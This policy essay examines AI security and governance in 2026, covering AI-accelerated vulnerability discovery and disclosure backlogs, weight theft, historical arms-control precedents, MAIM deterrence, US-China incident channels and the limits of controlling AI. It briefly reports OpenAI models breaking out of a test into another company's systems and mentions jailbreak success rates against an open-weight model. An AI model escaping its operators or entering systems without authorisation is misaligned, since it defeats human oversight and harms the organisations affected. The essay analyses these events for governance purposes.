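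Some of this has since changed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved sensitive models onto restricted computing clusters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, to improve security and alignment. A large number of repairs could mean that a company has become thorough or that it started with many flaws. Outsiders can't use these statements to place a company on RAND's scale, and an independent test against that scale would be more informative.

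### What AI did to vulnerability research in 2026

Cybersecurity's institutions developed when finding a serious flaw took an expert weeks. AI has made finding flaws much easier. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs published that year by the afternoon of 13 November 2026. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI.

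Part of the increase comes from more organisations being allowed to issue CVE numbers. According to the Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, this can raise the total without software getting any worse. The scoreboard counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months of the year, or about 7,200 a month. Together with CVE.ICU's figure, this suggests that the rate rose to roughly 16,000 a month in the autumn, which a gradual increase in the number of issuers would hardly explain.

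VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4% or so. This is reassuring about the typical flaw, and it lets security teams concentrate on a small minority. But a steady share of a doubled total still means roughly twice as many exploited flaws:

*2025: 48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 670*

*2026, to 13 November: 100,222 × 0.014 ≈ 1,400*

These figures are rough. A flaw may be counted in one year and first exploited in the next, and the Zero Day Clock advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published.

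Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. By 2 November, the model had found 37,966 possible flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

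The project's public ledger had 7,349 entries, which Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down using VulnCheck's analysis:

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

About 4% of the flaws that maintainers knew about were marked fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that in the two months to 2 November, the number of findings grew by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. The bottleneck was human labour. In October Anthropic said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by hand, and it began letting maintainers scan their own code and sort the results themselves. The maintainers of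 curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity and still had nine to assess.

The ledger probably makes the project look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck itself found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. A later tally reported by EconoTimes has 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws, which is still only about 12%.

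The duplicates are a warning of a different kind. They rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, and VulnCheck suggests that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Attackers can make the same discoveries. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as a reason for shortening its deadlines:

| Step | Before | From January 2027 |
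|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait before calling in an outside coordinator, if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait after a patch before publishing full details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

The argument is sound if a flaw stays secret for only a few weeks, since a long deadline then protects nobody. But volunteers who have not fixed a flaw in 90 days may well not fix it in 30, and the OpenEMR decoys show how fast attackers act after publication. Anthropic promises to send patches or workarounds where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. It also allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

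AI products also have security flaws of their own. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens in software that connects AI assistants to other systems. In late November, five had fixes, but many of those disclosed privately were still unfixed.

### Attackers with AI agents

At the 2025 roundtable, participants described attackers' use of AI as incremental, because phishing and stolen passwords already paid well. That has begun to change. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers combined software designed for authorised penetration tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The NCSC said none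 of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

In the same statement, as CyberScoop reported it, the NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is the best evidence that the cybersecurity model still works when attackers use AI, because old defences stop even faster attackers if people use them. However, the judgement covers only attacks that somebody noticed, during a few months when attackers mostly reused familiar methods. By early December the agency had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

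Security measures help only if people use them, which can't be assumed. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, blaming vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". The agency also complains of "tech on the cheap" in *Cyber chief*. Participants in the 2025 roundtable traced this to incentives, since a company pays the whole cost of better security while much of the benefit goes to its customers and to strangers. Responsibility is also often unclear when an AI system fails or someone misuses it.

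Software licences have long disclaimed most liability, so a maker can sell a program with basic flaws and leave customers to deal with the consequences. According to the Federation of American Scientists, several experts said that consumer law, purchasing rules and insurance had improved security where they created liability. An AI regime that copied cybersecurity's disclosure rules without fixing its incentives would probably end up with the same backlog.

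### Harm without a patch

Maersk could rebuild its network because the damage was to data and machines. Some cyber harm is permanent. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and a patient may die when a hospital's systems are down. But most victims recover, and a patch that works on one computer works on every identical one.

If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, there is no equivalent of a software patch. A vaccine is the closest thing, and the first fully tested one against Covid-19 was authorised nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Health services then had to deliver it to people one at a time. People are also hard to protect against deception. The roundtable's participants expected attackers to turn from exploiting code to impersonation and other ways of abusing people's trust as AI fixed more software flaws.

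Weight theft is another poor fit for "assume breach". A bank that detects a theft can reverse a payment or cancel a card, but a developer that detects the theft of its weights has already lost control of a copy. Developers therefore have to put most of their effort into preventing theft and catching the thief before the copying finishes.

Learning from failure has a similar limit. The Log4j volunteers' first fix didn't fully work, attackers took advantage, and the volunteers released another. A developer could learn in the same way from a model that entered three organisations' systems during a test, because people noticed and could stop it. If a system permanently escaped its operators, developers might not get a second attempt, so they need to learn as much as they can from failures that stay small. In July they did so because OpenAI chose to disclose its incident and Anthropic chose to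 search its own records.

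## Agreements between the great powers: joint ownership, deterrence and crisis channels

Governments impose licences and export controls on companies or other countries, so these rules do little to restrain the governments themselves. The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear arsenals, and an AI agreement built the same way would leave the United States and China free to develop whatever they liked. Some people have proposed restraining the leading powers through joint ownership of the technology, while others expect the threat of sabotage to stop anyone from seizing a dominant lead. The United States and China have so far agreed only to warn each other when an AI system causes a serious incident.

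### The 1946 plan for joint ownership

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study international control of atomic energy, and consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted a policy. The consultants doubted that inspection alone would work. If countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to show that outwardly legal work had a military purpose.

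The consultants therefore proposed an international authority that would own or control the mines and every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also do its own research, because otherwise its inspectors would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would notice and still have plants on theirs.

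Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a modified version in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Countries would also keep their vetoes.

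Each plan's order of steps favoured the side that proposed it. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own bomb project and let foreigners survey its uranium while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, the United States would have kept its lead. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

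Soviet leaders also expected countries friendly to Washington to hold a majority in the new authority. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the United States tested two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

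Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined". Distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union had been growing since early 1945, their interests conflicted around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. A better timetable might therefore not have saved the plan. But they also find that a radical proposal can become official policy. Influential Americans, including some officials who cared mainly about national power, seriously considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. Some of that support was cynical, and much of it didn't last.

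Zaidi and Dafoe warn against concluding too much from the outcome of a single case, and historians know less about its Soviet side than its American side. They also expect AI to be harder to control, partly because private companies lead its development and there has been no AI event comparable to Hiroshima. But in 2021 they thought the great powers' interests were less opposed than in 1946, which would make control easier.

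The problem of who goes first would be much the same with AI. If the leading country kept its best models until a joint authority was running, its rivals would have to stop work while they were behind. The leading country could instead hand over something valuable at each stage, such as chips or a share in running the largest data centres, so that its rivals would have gained something even if the agreement later collapsed.

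### Three ways to bind the leaders

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare joint ownership with companies' own norms and with national standards. They doubt that norms will be enough when a firm can profit from harming society, or that national standards will hold up when countries are competing to loosen them.

| Option | Who may have the technology | What the leading powers give up | Main problem with AI |
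|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation plus norms of use ("NPT+") | The countries that already have it | Some ways of using it | May work less well than it has for nuclear weapons |
| Verified restriction | Nobody, beyond an agreed limit | Development or use beyond the limit | The difficulties of checking may have no technical solution |
| International monopoly | One joint body | Their separate programmes | Could erode national sovereignty |

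Of the multilateral options, the first requires the least of the leaders and is the only one with a strong historical precedent for a powerful military technology. The monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than verified restriction because, as Oppenheimer's group argued, inspectors would only have to find unauthorised projects, not judge what authorised ones were doing. With AI, this advantage would shrink over time as better algorithms let secret projects use smaller clusters. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which option is most feasible, and recommend starting with steps that would help under all three.

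Their argument against verified restriction is mainly historical. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

The biological weapons ban fits this claim. When President Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969, the United States' nuclear arsenal already gave it a more reliable way to threaten mass destruction. The Soviet Union also had a nuclear arsenal but secretly expanded its biological programme anyway, so having a substitute doesn't guarantee compliance.

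Battleships are a harder case because countries agreed to limit them when aircraft carriers were still unproven and nothing could yet fully replace them. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped many of the most powerful warships of the time and capped their fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. But no country gave up battleships altogether, and they kept competing in cruisers and submarines, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. Japan, which resented its smaller share, announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

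The 1972 treaty on missile defence went further by banning the development of whole types of system, including those based in space or at sea. It lasted 30 years, but the interceptors of the time worked poorly and both sides could rely on the threat of retaliation instead. The United States left in 2002 because it wanted wider defences than the treaty allowed.

The claim mostly holds in these cases, though the naval treaty suggests that rivals may accept a cap on an important weapon if it preserves their relative positions. A cap on AI compute could in principle preserve them too. China would presumably object to a ratio based on today's chips, as Japan objected to its three-fifths ratio, and the United States would have little reason to offer a better one.

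### The dispute over a "CERN for AI"

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. It does no military work and publishes its results. People who want a "CERN for AI" often have quite different institutions in mind.

Some want a public research centre that would give scientists and smaller countries the computing power they can't afford alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has used the comparison to promote shared European computing facilities. Others want the leading countries to jointly fund a laboratory for safety research. The most ambitious version resembles the 1946 authority. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a secure joint laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere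 else.

Supporters of a joint laboratory argue that it would reduce the pressure to cut corners, because nobody would fall behind a rival by stopping to fix a problem, and that it could share the benefits more widely. Critics reply that CERN succeeded partly because discovering a new particle gives nobody a military or commercial advantage. A laboratory building the world's most capable model could hardly publish everything it learned, and whoever ran it would hold enormous power. Keeping the best model weights in one place would also give thieves a single target.

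ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, is a closer precedent than CERN in one respect, because the United States, China and Russia are all members. They share the research and make many of the parts. They signed the agreement in 2006, and research is now scheduled to begin in 2034. That pace would be too slow for a joint AI laboratory, whose technology would be out of date before it opened.

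The effect of a joint laboratory depends largely on whether companies and governments can continue their own frontier work. If they can, the laboratory is one more competitor, probably a slow one. If they can't, somebody has to enforce the ban, which again involves the difficulties of finding hidden clusters. A joint safety laboratory avoids this choice because it could study existing models without having the best one. It would still need developers to share models and report incidents, and it wouldn't restrain any government that wanted to go faster.

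### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI might not wait for a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it would try to sabotage the rival's project. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

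The argument for deterrence begins with a country making a rapid bid for superintelligence. If the country loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may gain weapons that make its rivals' nuclear deterrents useless. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they have a strong motive to stop the project first. They could secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, in the extreme case, bomb the building. A country that expects this response should decide that the bid isn't worth making.

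Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers already deter one another, but they don't expect this to stay stable without help. They want governments to spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Their wider strategy also includes keeping AI capabilities away from terrorists and making more chips at home.

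### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can wait to be sure it has been hit, because enough of them will survive. MAIM requires action before the rival succeeds, since afterwards it may be too late. A simplified calculation shows the problem. A government has reason to attack when:

*Chance the project succeeds × chance the attack prevents this × loss if the project succeeds > cost of the attack and the rival's response*

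Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project. If the project has a 10% chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only if the feared loss from the project is more than 20 times what the attacker would lose by attacking. If the project has a 90% chance, the feared loss need only be a little over twice as large. The threat to attack therefore becomes more believable as the project nears success and the time left to negotiate runs out.

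Detection is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Satellites and radar can spot a missile launch within minutes, but a satellite photograph of a large data centre doesn't show what the models inside can do. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves class the surveillance of rival AI projects as a "wicked" problem, one with no clean technical solution. Supporters can fairly answer that spies could probably learn a good deal about a project, since frontier companies employ thousands of people and have had weak security.

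But the strategy also calls for countries to protect their model weights much better, and many measures that would keep out a thief would also keep out a spy or saboteur. If both sides improved their security, each would know less about the other and be less able to interfere. If they agreed to be transparent about their data centres, that might make up for some of this, but it would bring back the difficulties of inspection.

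There is also no agreed definition of a "destabilizing" AI project that would justify an attack, whereas a nuclear explosion is easy to recognise. One candidate is a project in which AI systems carry out AI research with little human help, since progress might then accelerate sharply. But companies are handing over this work gradually, so there is no clear point at which a project meets that definition. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the scheme needs changes, including clearer red lines, before it would meet the conditions for deterrence.

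Nuclear red lines haven't always been clear either. During the Cold War, nobody knew exactly what would make the United States use nuclear weapons to defend West Berlin, and that uncertainty may have encouraged caution. But vague red lines are more dangerous when the threat is a preemptive attack, because a government could attack an AI project that posed no threat.

Sabotage has a mixed record. The Stuxnet virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and carried on. An attack on an AI company might have even less lasting effect if its model weights were backed up elsewhere, although rebuilding a ruined data centre would take a long time.

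Governments have also hesitated to attack a strong rival. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, and sounded out the Soviet Union about it. They decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China is far stronger now, and a strike on Chinese or American territory could start a war between nuclear powers.

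Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in an AI Frontiers article, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). As the title suggests, the best argument for deterrence is that the alternatives are also bad. They are an unrestrained race or a treaty that needs trust that doesn't exist. Governments may well sabotage each other's projects even if no one recommends it, in which case it would help to discuss the rules beforehand. These are good reasons to study deterrence and prepare for crises, but weak reasons to expect deterrence to hold. Once both sides in the nuclear rivalry could retaliate, they gained much less from enlarging their arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI's strategic value levels off in the same way, so states could keep being tempted to seek dominance.

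### Hotlines and incident agreements

Any threat of sabotage makes misunderstandings more dangerous. A training run might fail because of a software bug, and its owners might blame a foreign attack. Nuclear rivals faced similar risks and developed fairly simple ways to reduce them.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader took many hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The next year the two governments set up a direct link, which used teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other at once of an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion.

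In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. Their ships had been following each other closely, staging mock attacks and sometimes colliding. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, to signal their intentions and not to aim weapons at each other in mock attacks. Naval officers from both sides also met every year to review incidents. The agreement was easier to accept because it didn't limit how many ships either side could have. Serious incidents became less common after it was signed.

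After the accident at the Chernobyl power plant in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Countries responded within five months by adopting a convention that requires governments to report any nuclear accident likely to release radiation across borders. Governments can act quickly after a shock if they only have to agree to warn one another.

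A crisis channel is useful only if the other side answers. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The Cold War navies had an advantage because their officers already knew one another from the yearly meetings.

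### The US–China dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI at the Beijing summit in May 2026. The talks dealt mainly with keeping criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead.

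The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).

At the summit, China and the United States nevertheless committed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between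 their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the countries expected to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release.

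Such a channel could help keep an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and entered another company's systems. If they had entered a Chinese hospital's network instead, officials in Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate American attack. A quick warning could have explained what had happened and helped the hospital find the models.

However, the American government could send the warning only if it knew about the incident. The company would learn of it first, so an international channel needs to be backed by a domestic duty to report, like the 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER bill. Governments may also hesitate to send a warning that reveals a weakness in one of their leading companies. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify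 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1971 nuclear agreement, by contrast, specified what kind of accident required a message.

Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen left most of this unsettled. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend a November 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement as covering "major" military operations, and a person who takes only a few seconds to approve an AI's list of targets is arguably "involved".

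The official Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open or that the promised round of talks had produced anything. The next chance is a meeting between the two leaders at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

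The talks can be useful even though they haven't restrained anyone. The naval agreement of 1972 didn't either, but it made collisions less likely. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the case for establishing a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular meetings between the people who run AI testing in each country would probably strengthen the channel more than another statement by the presidents.

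### What the United Nations adds

China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside its talks with Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had already reported the split.

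The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and other groups to discuss how to govern AI, and first met in Geneva in July 2026. Both give a voice to the many countries that have no frontier developers but would still suffer from an AI accident.

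Neither the panel nor the dialogue can restrain a great power. The panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, the dialogue doesn't negotiate binding rules, and the resolution that created them excludes military AI. The panel also has no right to see a company's unreleased models or internal incident reports, so it will often know less than the developers about the most dangerous systems.

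Scientists can prepare for an agreement before governments are ready to sign it. In 1976 a group of seismologists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in Geneva to work out how to use a worldwide network to distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. They ran large trials of the network while political negotiations were deadlocked. When governments negotiated a comprehensive test ban in the 1990s, they could build on a method that experts from rival countries had already tested together. The treaty still isn't in force, partly because the United States and China have never ratified it, but its monitoring stations have detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

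The UN's AI panel has no comparable task. Governments could give one to a separate technical group, which might test ways to confirm how much compute a data centre has used without exposing its code. American and Chinese engineers could run these tests on a small cluster without either country first accepting a limit.

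## Whether full control is achievable

Even if the United States and China agreed on a compute limit and kept to it, they would control only who can train the largest models. "Controlling" AI can also mean controlling what users do with a model or what the model itself does, and a measure that works for one of these may do nothing for the others.

Control over possession concerns who has a capability, as with nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors count material. Control over use concerns what people do with something they may lawfully have. The chemical weapons ban, for example, lets a water utility buy chlorine but forbids an army to put it in a shell. Control over behaviour concerns whether a system stays within the limits its operators set. In a reactor, engineers rely on control rods and a containment building for this.

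An AI company can have one kind of control over a model and lack another. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who has it and most control over how it is used, even if the model does exactly what its users ask. A model may also break out of a test even though its developer guards the weights well.

Full control would mean succeeding at all three indefinitely, so that no unauthorised person ever obtained or misused a dangerous capability and no system ever escaped its operators. The case against it rests on four premises:

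1. The cost of reaching any given level of capability falls over time.
2. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies.
3. Many companies and governments hold the capability or soon will, and no single authority governs them all.
4. One failure by one holder is enough.

If all four are true, somebody unauthorised will eventually get the capability. The argument is mainly about possession, though losing control over possession usually means losing control over use as well.

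### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year, and individual models fit that trend. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which its developer released for anyone to download 21 months later, scored higher on Epoch AI's index but took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a sixth as much.

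Using a capability gets cheaper too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how far models could get through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A long attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85, which few criminals would find a serious obstacle. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released less than seven months later, got just as far for an estimated $46.

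But the premise applies only to a fixed level of capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes "frontier targets", such as watching whoever is building the most advanced system, from "fixed-capability targets", such as stopping novices from engineering smallpox. Most fears about terrorists and criminals involve fixed-capability targets.

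### Copies that nobody can recall

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*. Stanford researchers then built a derivative called Alpaca for less than $600. They took it offline because of safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it stayed on GitHub.

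Licence terms do little to control how open-weight models are used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it. Some developers set hardly any limits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners.

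This premise is almost certainly true for any model whose weights have left the developer's computers. For a model whose weights are still there, it applies only if they are stolen or leaked, and how likely that is remains a separate question.

### How far open-weight models lag

An unauthorised user doesn't need to steal a frontier model if a developer somewhere will soon give away one that is nearly as good. Several groups have measured this delay using different methods.

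Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on a general index. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for every day from January to May 2026 and averages the results. To compare hacking ability, AISI ran its own tests, while Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

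| Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months (6 for the best American one) |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (6 on a stricter test) |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
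| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December.

The true gap is probably larger than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders can't include them in comparisons. AISI points out that its own comparison tends to overstate the gap, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

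It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. On hacking, it has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI had found for the open models of early and mid-2025. On general ability, Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four. Mozilla estimates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up within about a year, but that seems unlikely while their developers rely partly on distilling closed models.

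Even after a large advance, the delay before similar capabilities spread can be short. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it could build complex cyberattacks on its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts the model around seven months ahead of the trend. Five months after the restriction, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could also build attacks from start to finish. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 may not be as good at building such attacks as Mythos Preview, but the restriction clearly gave defenders months rather than years.

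### How many holders there are

*Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. American law can't stop those releases. In June 2026, while export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described it as matching the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

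Even within one country, developers decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when a company should do so, which means one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly leaves out open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open weights in the summer and decided against it.

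Far fewer companies make the most capable models. On 1 September 2026, the top four models in one widely used ranking were all closed, and the next four were open. American government testers at CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later replaced GLM-5.2 as the best open model, but British and American officials found that it also trailed far behind and couldn't carry out the hardest attacks (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). When the most dangerous capabilities first appear, only a handful of companies have them, but that number then grows quickly.

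### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose ten organisations hold a model that nobody else should have, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing the weights to a thief or a careless employee. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is:

*1 − (1 − yearly chance)^(holders × years)*

Over five years that gives 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If every holder cut its yearly risk to 0.5%, the chance would still be about 22%. Having fewer holders helps as well:

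| Holders | 2% a year each | 0.5% a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 22% |
| 3 | 26% | 7% |

The 2% and 0.5% are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real risk. The calculation still shows how demanding full control would be. To keep the five-year chance below 5%, each of the ten holders would have to keep its yearly risk to about one in 1,000, even as attackers improved.

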